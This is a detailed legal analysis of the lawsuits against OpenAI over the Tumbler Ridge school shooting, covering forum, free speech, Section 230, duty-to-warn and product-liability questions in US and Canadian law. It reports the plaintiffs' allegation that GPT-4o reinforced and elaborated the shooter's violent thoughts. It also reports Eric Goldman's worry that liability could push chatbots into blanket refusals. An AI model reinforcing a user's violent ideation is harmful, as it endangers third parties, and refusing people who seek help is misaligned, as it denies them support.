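In the Scottish plane crash case, the manufacturers' best argument was that they could not bring the other possible culprits into an American trial. OpenAI can make a similar argument. It could add a public body to the case in British Columbia and ask the court to make that body pay part of any award, but it could not add the Canadian government in San Francisco, because foreign governments are generally immune in American courts from claims over injuries that happened outside the United States.

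The province has weakened this argument by suing. Under section 1607 of title 28, a foreign government that sues in the United States loses its immunity from counterclaims arising from the same events. British Columbia's *Police Act* also makes the province liable for the negligence of RCMP officers who serve as its provincial police, as they do in towns as small as Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI may therefore be able to counterclaim in the province's own suit that the police were negligent, and the province would have to pay any damages.

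That would not settle the question in the other 40 suits. A California jury could still assign a share of the fault to a police force or clinic that is not part of the case, which would reduce what OpenAI owes for pain and suffering. For medical bills and lost income, OpenAI might have to pay the full amount and then sue the others in Canada. This is a disadvantage of a San Francisco trial, but a smaller one than in the Scottish case, where the manufacturers might have paid for a crash that was entirely someone else's fault.

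### Is the public interest greater in British Columbia?

OpenAI argues that the cases raise questions about how British Columbia polices its towns, treats mental illness, regulates guns and runs its schools. The company also told the court, according to MLex, that the suits will overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". Judges take this kind of argument seriously. The shooting devastated a small Canadian town, and few people in San Francisco have any connection with it.

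The plaintiffs can answer that they have accused only OpenAI and Altman, and that the police and the schools come into the case largely because OpenAI wants to discuss them. If a company could make a lawsuit foreign by blaming foreigners, it could avoid its home court almost whenever the injury happened abroad. That answer is slightly overstated, because a jury could not decide whether a warning would have worked without hearing about the Canadian police. But whether a warning would have worked is a separate issue from the alleged decision to stay silent.

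The point about overlap is weaker. A lawsuit in Vancouver would be just as separate from a police investigation or a regulator's inquiry as one in San Francisco. A court in either city could reach conclusions inconsistent with those of the police or the regulator.

OpenAI calls California's interest "generalized", but it has described that interest in two ways. The motion that MLex quoted describes an interest in "adjudicating claims" against companies with headquarters in the state, while the one that Weichel quoted describes an interest in "regulating" them, which is harder to dismiss. In September 2025, California enacted a statute specifically for AI companies, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Although the statute came after OpenAI reviewed the shooter's account and does not require anyone to call the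 police about a dangerous user, it suggests that the state cares how these companies handle danger.

OpenAI also refers to British Columbia's "jurors", which is slightly odd, given how strong its own grounds for opposing a jury there would be.

### What does the province want?

British Columbia's government has not publicly asked for the cases to be heard in the province. On 3 September, the day after MLex reported OpenAI's first motion, Premier David Eby said the 30 new plaintiffs had the province's full support, according to The Canadian Press. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, after OpenAI's position had been in the news for days.

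Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, pointed to where OpenAI made its decision. She also hinted that the province hopes to get the shooter's chat history through an American court. According to Weichel, she said OpenAI had refused to share it with the government, which could demand it through discovery.

These statements are about where the province wants its own case heard. Nobody has reported the province responding to OpenAI's forum motion, though it may have filed a response that reporters did not cover. McIntyre attributes the 5 November opposition to the individual plaintiffs, and a lawyer for the province declined to comment to her later that month.

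The province's decision to sue in San Francisco still weakens OpenAI's argument more than any other fact. OpenAI is asking Corley to protect British Columbia's interest in examining its own institutions, but the elected government that runs or funds most of those institutions wants her to hear its case. Having the province as a plaintiff also makes evidence easier to get, because it must answer OpenAI's requests for its own documents on policing, health and schools. The RCMP, however, is a federal force and would hold its own files.

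OpenAI can reasonably reply that the province might be partly to blame, and that a government in that position could prefer a court far from the witnesses to its own mistakes. The province also wants money. A judge should therefore be careful about treating its choice of court as a neutral statement of what is good for British Columbians.

*BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports Sharma saying that the case "highlights the urgent need for strong national safeguards" for AI and online platforms. OpenAI could cite this remark to argue that a dispute about Canada's national safeguards belongs in Canada. But Sharma was talking about future legislation, which courts in both countries lack the power to enact.

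Corley must also consider what would happen if she treated the suits differently, for example by keeping the province's case and dismissing the families'. Reviewers, police officers and teachers might then have to give the same evidence in two countries, which was one of the reasons an Arizona court dismissed the New Zealand plane crash case. Gebala has dropped her Canadian suit, so for now all the known plaintiffs are in one court. That favours treating all 41 suits alike, whether she keeps or dismisses them.

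### OpenAI's opposite request in Ontario

While OpenAI was asking Corley to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada, it was arguing in Ontario's courts that other Canadian plaintiffs should sue it in the United States. A group of news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024, alleging that it copied their articles without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. The Canadian Press, whose reports are a main source on the Tumbler Ridge cases, is also a plaintiff.

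In an Ontario copyright case, OpenAI argued that the alleged conduct took place outside Canada, according to *Ontario court confirms jurisdiction in OpenAI copyright dispute*, a summary by the Vancouver law firm RBS. The company's main argument was that the Ontario court had no jurisdiction. Its fallback, the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains, was forum non conveniens, the argument that a court elsewhere would be more appropriate.

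The Ontario Superior Court rejected both arguments in November 2025. Mondaq's *Canadian media vs OpenAI Ontario court gives a procedural greenlight* lists some of the connections the judge relied on: OpenAI had allegedly taken data from Canadian websites, made contracts in Ontario and sold its services there. The publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght (2025), reports that the judge also found that the United States was not a clearly more appropriate place for the case. But the judge dismissed the claims against four of the OpenAI companies. Sookman thought the judge's reasons overlooked leading cases on jurisdiction, and he doubted some of the findings.

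The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Sookman says Justice B. W. Miller wrote the court's reasons. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had filed their opposition eight days earlier, so they could not have cited the decision. The San Francisco court's rules let them send Corley a relevant new ruling before a hearing.

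The plaintiffs would want the judge to notice how differently OpenAI treats its headquarters in the two disputes. In Ontario, OpenAI argued that an American court should hear the case because the company was based in the United States and had acted there. In San Francisco, it describes itself as one of the companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state" and argues that the place of injury is what matters. The plaintiffs could fairly say that OpenAI seems to prefer the country where it was not sued.

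The two positions conflict in emphasis but are not strictly contradictory, because the disputes differ in ways that matter to this test. In the copyright case, OpenAI holds much of the important evidence, which is about how it collected text and trained its models, and no police force or hospital is involved. The Tumbler Ridge cases also turn on an alleged decision inside OpenAI, but they involve a physical attack in Canada and many people outside the company who know something about it. A company could honestly believe that the copyright case belongs in the United States and the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in Canada.

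The plaintiffs also cannot use the Ontario case to stop OpenAI from making its argument. American courts sometimes hold a party to what it said in an earlier case, a rule called judicial estoppel, but normally only if the earlier court accepted the argument, and the Ontario courts rejected OpenAI's.

OpenAI can cite the Ontario ruling as proof that a Canadian court is willing to exercise jurisdiction over it. Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)* lists OpenAI OpCo, also a defendant in the Tumbler Ridge suits, among the companies that must answer the publishers' claims. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI spent two years resisting that jurisdiction, and that Corley should not rely on its willingness to be sued in Canada without a binding promise.

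### Which arguments are strongest?

OpenAI's strongest argument concerns the Canadian witnesses who are not suing. If the police or a clinic made serious mistakes, a San Francisco jury might hear about them only through recordings and partial files, and could blame OpenAI for too much of the harm. OpenAI's next best points are that the shooting happened in British Columbia and that all the known plaintiffs are Canadian, so their choice of court gets less weight than a Californian's would. It can also cite the real possibility that Corley would have to apply British Columbia law to damages.

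The plaintiffs' strongest argument concerns the alleged decision itself. They sued a company in its own city over what its leaders allegedly did there, and the people who know most about it are probably within the court's reach. OpenAI also has to show that the balance strongly favours British Columbia, so the cases should stay in California if the balance is close. The complaint about low damages in British Columbia helps the plaintiffs' opposition least, however important it was in their choice to sue in California.

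The decision may depend largely on how specific OpenAI has been. A sworn statement naming the officers and clinicians it needs, explaining what they know and showing that they would not cooperate could strengthen the case for British Columbia. General appeals to the province's interests are less likely to persuade Corley, who gave similar ones little weight in her December order on the shooter's conversations, according to The Canadian Press.

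## What risks do the plaintiffs take by suing in the United States?

Apart from dismissal on forum grounds, the plaintiffs' main risk in San Francisco is a First Amendment defence. OpenAI can argue that the US Constitution protects what ChatGPT told the shooter, an argument that would have much less force in British Columbia. Section 230, a US statute that shields online services, could also help the company. Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone is just as uncertain, but the plaintiffs would face that question in either country.

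The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to call the police, and the main obstacle to that claim is showing that the company had a legal duty to do so. They also blame the way ChatGPT answered Van Rootselaar, and a free speech defence threatens that claim much more than the first. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Gebala's complaint, which alleges that the model GPT-4o "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts".

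### Are chatbot conversations like books and video games?

The First Amendment applies even though most of the plaintiffs are private people suing a company. It restricts the government, and a court that orders someone to pay damages is using government power. The US Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it threw out a $500,000 libel award to an Alabama city official. For the same reason, Corley would have to respect the First Amendment even if she applied British Columbia law to everything else.

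In its motion of 18 November, OpenAI compared chatbot conversations to books and video games, and a strong precedent supports the comparison with games. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children. It held that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, and refused to create a new exception for violent material.

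If the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, the plaintiffs must show that they fall under an established exception, such as the one for incitement, which covers speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account eight months before the shooting, so the plaintiffs would struggle to show that anything in it incited imminent violence. Her second account may contain later exchanges, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove intent.

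American courts have rejected similar claims against entertainment companies. In December 1997 a 14-year-old boy shot and killed three girls at his high school near Paducah, Kentucky. The girls' parents sued the companies behind violent games he had played, a film he had watched and websites he had visited. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *James v. Meow Media* (2002). It held that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting, that the ideas in a game are not a product, and that liability would raise serious free speech problems. Those companies knew nothing about the boy, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and the company had banned her because of them.

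### How can the plaintiffs answer?

The San Francisco court's usual timetable would have given the plaintiffs until 2 December to respond to the motion. In a similar case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband died. She has already answered the free speech argument, telling a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

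The distinction between speech and conduct should help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs even more, because their main accusation is that OpenAI did not call the police. A jury could find the company liable for that without deciding that anything ChatGPT wrote was unlawful. OpenAI could reply that a duty to report would force it to speak and make users afraid to talk freely. That is a fair policy concern, but American states have long required doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse, so it is hard to argue that the Constitution forbids every duty to report danger.

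The plaintiffs need other arguments to defend their claims about ChatGPT's answers. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a Los Angeles radio station that offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced a car off the road and killed the driver. The court rejected the station's free speech defence because people can also carelessly cause physical injury through words. ChatGPT also responds to people in real time, which makes it more like the radio contest than a novel. But the station urged its listeners to hurry, and the plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT did something comparable.

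An American publisher also lost this kind of argument after a contract killer who had studied its manual *Hit Man* murdered three people in Maryland in 1993. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the victims' relatives to sue, holding that the First Amendment does not protect someone who knowingly helps a murderer. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not concede that. The plaintiffs' aiding and abetting claim therefore needs evidence that the company knew of a planned crime and helped with it, which is much more than evidence that it ignored a warning.

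Van Rootselaar's nationality may help the plaintiffs. Companies often defend speech by relying on their customers' right to receive it, but the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, so OpenAI probably cannot rely on the rights of a Canadian user in British Columbia. It could still assert its own rights as an American company and argue that a judgment against it would change what ChatGPT tells Americans.

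### What have American courts said about chatbot output?

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

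Character Technologies had compared its chatbots to video games and other protected media, much as OpenAI does now. Conway reasoned that courts protect games because they express somebody's ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. OpenAI could try to explain this, for example by pointing to the choices its staff make when they train a model to answer in a particular way. But emphasising those choices would make it easier for the plaintiffs to blame OpenAI for the answers.

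*Garcia* helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs but is not a strong precedent. Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She is a trial judge in Florida, so her ruling does not bind Corley. No appeals court had a chance to review it before the parties turned to settlement talks, which Brumfiel reports were under way by April 2026.

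A Georgia judge treated ChatGPT's output more like ordinary speech when she ruled against the radio host Mark Walters in his libel suit against OpenAI in 2025. She applied the fault rules from *Sullivan* and later cases, and ruled against him partly because, as a public figure, he had not shown that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. She did not have to decide whether a chatbot's words are always speech, but her ruling shows that a court can apply free speech rules to a chatbot's answer without asking whether a person composed it.

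In 2026, OpenAI's motions raised related questions before federal judges in Florida and San Francisco. In the Florida State University litigation, the company says it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because human reviewers had studied the shooter's account. Winning in Florida on lack of knowledge would therefore not help OpenAI much in San Francisco, but a ruling that ChatGPT's answers are fully protected speech could help it a lot.

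### Eric Goldman's objection

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law at Santa Clara University, thinks it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as a defective product. He told Brumfiel that the real issue is free speech. He acknowledged that speech sometimes contributes to bad choices, but questioned whether lawsuits are the right way to regulate it. He also worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them, and noted that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear.

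He worries in part that a company facing huge verdicts will make its product refuse anything risky. Someone who wants help with violent thoughts might then get a refusal instead of a conversation. That would seriously harm people who are not in court. The plaintiffs can respond that they want ChatGPT to challenge such users and direct them to real help, not refuse to talk to them. But a jury awarding damages would not specify how OpenAI should design that response, so the company might choose refusals because they are legally safer.

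Goldman's objection is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns a decision by the company's staff about one user and does not depend on ChatGPT's words being the defect. It does raise questions about privacy and false alarms. Goldman acknowledges that negligence and defective-product suits, which he calls "the new frontier of Internet law", are growing.

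### When must someone warn about a dangerous person?

American law generally does not require anyone to control a dangerous person or warn potential victims, even when a warning would be easy. The main exception is for people with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim. California's Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), in which three athletes sued sports bodies over sexual abuse by their coach. The court said that policy reasons can limit a duty but cannot create one, so a judge must first find a special relationship or another recognised source of duty, such as the defendant's own part in creating the danger.

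Stacey relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

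California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim or calling the police. The court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient.

The facts of *Tarasoff* resemble the allegations against OpenAI in one respect, since someone who saw the danger allegedly wanted to act and a superior said no. But the court held that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, even though they had questioned him and a psychologist considered him dangerous. OpenAI can argue that its reviewers are more like the officers than the psychologist.

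*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) poses another problem for the plaintiffs. In that case, a county released a teenager who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he got out. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because the teenager had threatened no particular child. The plaintiffs would therefore want evidence that Van Rootselaar's conversations pointed to her old school or to particular people. If she wrote only about shootings in general, OpenAI could win even if Corley compared it to a therapist. The plaintiffs could reply that the court in *Thompson* doubted whether warning a whole neighbourhood would have worked, whereas OpenAI could have given police the details of a single account.

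### Could ChatGPT count as a therapist?

Therapists complained that *Tarasoff* required them to predict violence, so California's legislature limited the duty to protect in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a therapist is liable for failing to protect someone from a patient only if the patient told the therapist of "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to alert the victim and the police has met the duty.

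Section 43.92 covers professions listed elsewhere in California law, such as psychiatrists and licensed psychologists. According to McIntyre, OpenAI argues that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT" belong to those professions, which is clearly true. The plaintiffs have to answer that *Tarasoff* came before the statute and rests on a relationship, not a licence. The statute protects therapists from some of the liability that judges had already created, and does not itself create the duty. If it doesn't apply to OpenAI, then OpenAI can't claim its protection either.

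This argument is clever but unlikely to succeed. A judge would hesitate to give a software company a heavier duty than a psychiatrist has, and would probably apply something like the statute's limits to OpenAI anyway. A therapist also agrees to treat a particular patient, has training in assessing danger and can start the process of detaining someone in hospital. OpenAI could close Van Rootselaar's account and call the police, but had no other power over her.

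The claim that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users is also too broad. Huge numbers of people discuss their feelings with chatbots, and a duty based on that alone would make OpenAI responsible for assessing all of them. Corley could more easily accept a narrow duty that applies only once trained employees have read a user's messages and concluded that the user is likely to hurt someone. That duty would fit the plaintiffs' allegations and would not apply to most conversations. It would still be new, and federal judges are often reluctant to extend state law further than the state's own courts have.

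Tim Marple used to work in the part of OpenAI that looks for threats, and now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. A critic of OpenAI, he was not surprised that it failed to call the police, and he told Brumfiel that mandatory reporting laws are needed. But OpenAI could use his call for new laws in its defense, because it implies that existing laws do not clearly require a report.

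### Did OpenAI take on the duty by screening users?

The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI volunteered to protect others. Under California law, someone who starts a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others must perform it with reasonable care. A careless volunteer is liable only if the carelessness made the danger worse, someone was hurt because people relied on the service, or the volunteer had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim.

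In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched silicone for a related company. California's Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because the company had not taken on the research as a service needed to protect the women. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its reviewers had nothing to do with protecting other people, because its screening of conversations looks like a service meant partly to protect the public.

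The additional requirement is harder for the plaintiffs to meet. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge seems to have known that OpenAI had read the shooter's conversations, so they could hardly have relied on it to act. Closing the account also did not obviously make her more dangerous. There is little reason to think that the police would have noticed her some other way if OpenAI had not been watching, though the plaintiffs might argue this.

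In a blog post published the day before the first suits and quoted by Brumfiel, OpenAI said that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". People might rely on that promise in future, but it came too late for anyone to have relied on it before the shooting. A ruling for the plaintiffs on this point could also discourage other companies from screening conversations, because a company that does not screen them would not have voluntarily taken on a duty.

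### Does calling ChatGPT a defective product avoid the problem?

Product liability is a better way around the no-duty rule. California holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products without requiring proof of carelessness. Its Supreme Court extended this rule to bystanders in 1969, so a student in Tumbler Ridge would not need any relationship with OpenAI. The plaintiffs can make a similar argument in their negligence claim, because a company that makes someone more dangerous has helped create the risk, not just failed to rescue people from it.

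But the plaintiffs would then have to show that ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI could raise the free speech defence again. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because publishers might otherwise be afraid to print them. The court suggested that software could count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

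Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*, allowing product claims about defects in the app itself but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Some of the Tumbler Ridge allegations clearly concern design rather than what ChatGPT said, such as a weak system for catching banned users and a missing alert to a human reviewer. The allegation that GPT-4o agreed too readily with violent thoughts is harder to classify, because the plaintiffs would call this a flaw in how the model works, while OpenAI would argue that they are objecting to what it said.

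The plaintiffs also have to prove that a better design would probably have prevented the shooting. A California appeals court rejected a similar claim in *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, had hit another car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have made the app stop working at driving speed, a feature it had already patented. The court ruled that Apple had no duty to prevent the crash and that the driver, not the phone's design, had caused it. OpenAI would make the same argument about someone who chose to commit murder. The plaintiffs could reply that their case is different because ChatGPT strengthened the shooter's wish to hurt people, whereas FaceTime only distracted a driver.

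### Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 US statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why a person defamed on a social network usually cannot sue the network. McIntyre reports the free speech and duty arguments in the November motion but does not mention a Section 230 defence. OpenAI may still have raised one, or may do so later.

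Section 230 would probably not protect ChatGPT's own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing. The Ninth Circuit has held that a service loses the protection if it helps create the unlawful content, and ChatGPT composes its own answers. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion in *Garcia*.

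OpenAI has a better argument about the messages Van Rootselaar wrote, because it could say that the plaintiffs want to punish it for how it handled a user's content. But the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman said that two men had used a modelling website to find and rape her, and that the site's owner already knew about them. The court held that Section 230 did not block her claim, because the owner could have warned users without removing or changing anything on the site. OpenAI could likewise have called the police without changing any messages. However, the website's owner had learned of the danger from an outside source, while OpenAI learned of it from the user's own messages.

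The court in *Internet Brands* did not decide whether the website had a duty to warn. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found that another website had no duty to warn a man who died after buying drugs from someone he met there. It reasoned that the site's features treated all content alike and did not create the danger. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would argue that ChatGPT did more than connect people, but *Dyroff* suggests that their case could still fail even if they overcame a Section 230 defense.

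### Would British Columbia be easier?

OpenAI would have fewer legal protections in British Columbia, but the plaintiffs would lose some of the advantages of California law. The table is based on the assumption that each court applies its local law.

| | San Francisco | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech as a defence to negligence | yes, if the claim targets protected speech | no constitutional defence between private parties |
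| Statute shielding online services | Section 230, though it fits chatbots badly | no direct equivalent |
| Therapist's duty to protect a victim | established, within limits set by statute | unsettled |
| Claim over a defective product | no need to prove carelessness | the plaintiff must prove carelessness |

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects free expression, but it applies only to governments. Unlike American courts, Canadian courts don't treat a judge's order in a private lawsuit as government action. In *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the rule in *Sullivan* and upheld a libel award of C$1.6 million to a government lawyer. But it said judges should develop the common law in keeping with the Charter's values. OpenAI could therefore argue that a new duty to report users would discourage free expression, but a judge would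 weigh this alongside other considerations.

Canada has not passed an equivalent of Section 230. Its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico contains similar language, but allows Canada to comply through existing case law. This difference mattered when Frank Giustra, a British Columbia businessman, sued Twitter in the province over users' posts that tied him to a false conspiracy theory about child abuse. Twitter argued that the case belonged in California, but in 2021 a judge kept it in British Columbia, partly because American law would have left Giustra without a remedy. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have chosen the legal system that Giustra wanted to avoid, although their claims, unlike his, are not about other people's words.

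The plaintiffs would find a duty to warn about as hard to establish in British Columbia. To decide whether to recognize a new duty of care, a Canadian judge applies a test from *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001). The judge asks whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and whether the relationship between the two sides was close enough to make a duty fair. If so, the judge considers whether wider policy reasons weigh against it. This test is more flexible than California's, which requires a special relationship, and it does not depend on whether ChatGPT resembles a therapist.

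Canadian courts are still cautious about requiring people to act. The 2006 decision on party hosts described three situations in which they may do so: when the defendant draws people into a danger it created or controls, when it supervises someone vulnerable, and when it performs a public role or runs a business with responsibilities to the public. OpenAI might fit the last, but it would argue that a business usually owes such responsibilities to customers and people nearby, not to strangers in a town where it has no premises.

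In *Smith v. Jones*, a psychiatrist's patient planned to kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure if there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the potential harm was serious injury or death, and the danger was imminent. This test is a little broader than the one in *Thompson* because a group can be enough. But it covers only when someone *may* break a legally protected confidence. Canadian privacy statutes similarly allow companies to disclose personal information in an emergency without requiring them to do so. OpenAI could not easily claim that Canadian law had stopped it from calling, but the plaintiffs would still need a rule that obliged it to call.

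The best Canadian precedent for a duty to warn is *Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto* (1998), in which an Ontario judge awarded a woman about C$220,000 because police knew that a serial rapist was attacking women in her neighbourhood and deliberately did not warn them. But OpenAI has no public role comparable to that of the police, who have a legal duty to protect the public and, in that case, had identified a small group of likely victims.

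The plaintiffs would also need detailed evidence of foreseeability. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers stole an unlocked car from an Ontario garage and crashed it, leaving one of them with a catastrophic brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed him no duty of care. The owner could have foreseen a theft, but the evidence did not show that he should have foreseen an injury. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account for violence, so the plaintiffs have a much better argument than the injured boy did. They would still need the June 2025 conversations and review notes to show how foreseeable an attack on other people was.

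## What follows if the court keeps the cases, and what if it dismisses them?

If Judge Corley keeps the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI will normally have to wait until after a trial to appeal that decision, and the first jury probably won't sit in 2027. If she dismisses them in favor of British Columbia, the plaintiffs can appeal at once or start again there. British Columbia's courts almost certainly have jurisdiction over OpenAI's main operating company, but the bereaved parents' claims would lose most of their value there. The ruling will therefore affect any settlement, even if no case reaches a jury.

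### One judge and 41 suits

The federal rules let a judge combine cases that raise a common question, either entirely or only for certain steps. In *Hall v. Hall* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that combined cases remain legally separate, so each plaintiff keeps their own judgment and right to appeal. Corley can therefore order a single round of discovery and rule once on an argument that affects every case, then hold separate trials.

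Judges usually ask plaintiffs in large groups of cases to choose lead lawyers who speak for all of them. That should be easy for the individual plaintiffs, who share a legal team. The province has its own lawyers, and its position is more complicated because OpenAI may bring a counterclaim against it.

The other ChatGPT cases in California's state courts went through a similar process. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in February to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI. He paused them until a trial judge took over.

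### Test trials

A judge with dozens of similar suits rarely tries them all. The two sides first prepare a few representative cases, which American lawyers call bellwethers. The verdicts show what jurors think of the evidence and how much they award, and the parties often settle the rest.

The San Francisco federal court used this method for lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller that thousands of people blamed for their cancer. In the first trial, Judge Vince Chhabria had the jury decide whether Roundup had caused Edwin Hardeman's cancer before hearing how the manufacturer, Monsanto, had behaved. In March 2019 the jury awarded Hardeman about US$80 million, which Chhabria reduced to about US$25 million. After that verdict and two others in state court, Monsanto's new owner, Bayer, announced in June 2020 that it would pay up to US$10.9 billion, mostly to settle existing and future Roundup claims.

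OpenAI might want the trial divided in a similar way. The jury would first decide whether a call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have prevented the shooting, so it would hear about policing in British Columbia before it heard about OpenAI's executives. If the jury answered no, the claim over OpenAI's failure to call would fail. The plaintiffs would want one continuous trial.

The Tumbler Ridge suits all concern one attack and one alleged decision, so they have more in common with one another than the Roundup suits, in which every plaintiff had a different medical history. But the losses vary widely, so a useful set of test cases would include a death, Gebala's injuries, and a student or teacher who escaped physical harm. California's Supreme Court held in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989) that a bystander can recover for the shock of seeing someone hurt only if the victim is a close relative.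 Most of the uninjured eyewitnesses would therefore have to argue that the shooter put them in danger too, and a verdict for a bereaved parent would be little help in predicting their chances.

A test verdict carries more risk for OpenAI than for the plaintiffs in the other suits, who are not automatically bound by it. In 1942 California abandoned the rule that only someone who took part in the earlier case could rely on its findings. If the first jury found OpenAI negligent, the remaining plaintiffs could ask Corley to treat that question as settled. OpenAI could not use a win against them in the same way, because they would not yet have had a chance to argue their own cases. Judges can refuse to apply an earlier finding when doing so would be unfair, for instance because juries have reached conflicting verdicts.

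### Will there be a trial in 2027?

The first seven suits all ask for juries. Global News reported in April that the families' lawyers expected trials the following year, but no news outlet has since reported a trial date. Federal judges normally set a timetable within a few months of a case's start. They can delay it for good reason, and a dispute about which country should hear the case could plausibly count as one.

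Hardeman's trial began three years after he sued, which is about typical for the few US federal civil cases that reach trial. At that pace, the April suits would reach a jury in 2029. Corley could move faster, since the plaintiffs share lawyers and much of the evidence is in one company's files. But she must still rule on OpenAI's motions, and the two sides must then finish discovery, so a 2027 trial looks optimistic.

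Gebala might have had an earlier trial in state court. California law lets a child under 14 with an injury claim demand priority, and a judge who grants it must normally start the trial within 120 days. Federal courts don't follow that rule.

### Who can appeal the forum ruling?

The plaintiffs could appeal a dismissal immediately because it ends the case. If the court refuses to dismiss, the defendants would generally have to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The US Supreme Court applied that rule to forum non conveniens decisions in *Van Cauwenberghe v. Biard* (1988). It reasoned that a judge has to look into the merits to decide which evidence matters and where it is, so an appeals court should not review the question separately before trial.

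A narrow exception in section 1292(b) of title 28 lets a trial judge certify an order for early appeal if it involves a controlling legal question with substantial room for disagreement, and if an early answer could help end the case sooner. The appeals court must also agree to hear it. R.J. Reynolds got its early appeal in *Tuazon* this way. OpenAI would have trouble doing the same if Corley simply found its California reviewers more important than the Canadian police, because that would be a judgment about evidence. A dispute about whether British Columbia's law on child deaths provides an adequate remedy would be a better candidate.

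An early appeal does not pause the case unless a judge orders a pause. If OpenAI had to wait until after a verdict to appeal, it could still argue that the trial should have been held in Canada, but an appeals court would be reluctant to throw out a completed trial because Canada would have been more convenient.

### What would OpenAI have to promise?

Judges often attach conditions to a forum dismissal so that the defendant cannot block the second lawsuit. The defendant usually has to do some or all of the following:

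- accept the foreign court's power over it;
- give up any defence that the plaintiffs sued too late, at least for the time they spent in the American court;
- make its documents and employees available;
- pay any final judgment.

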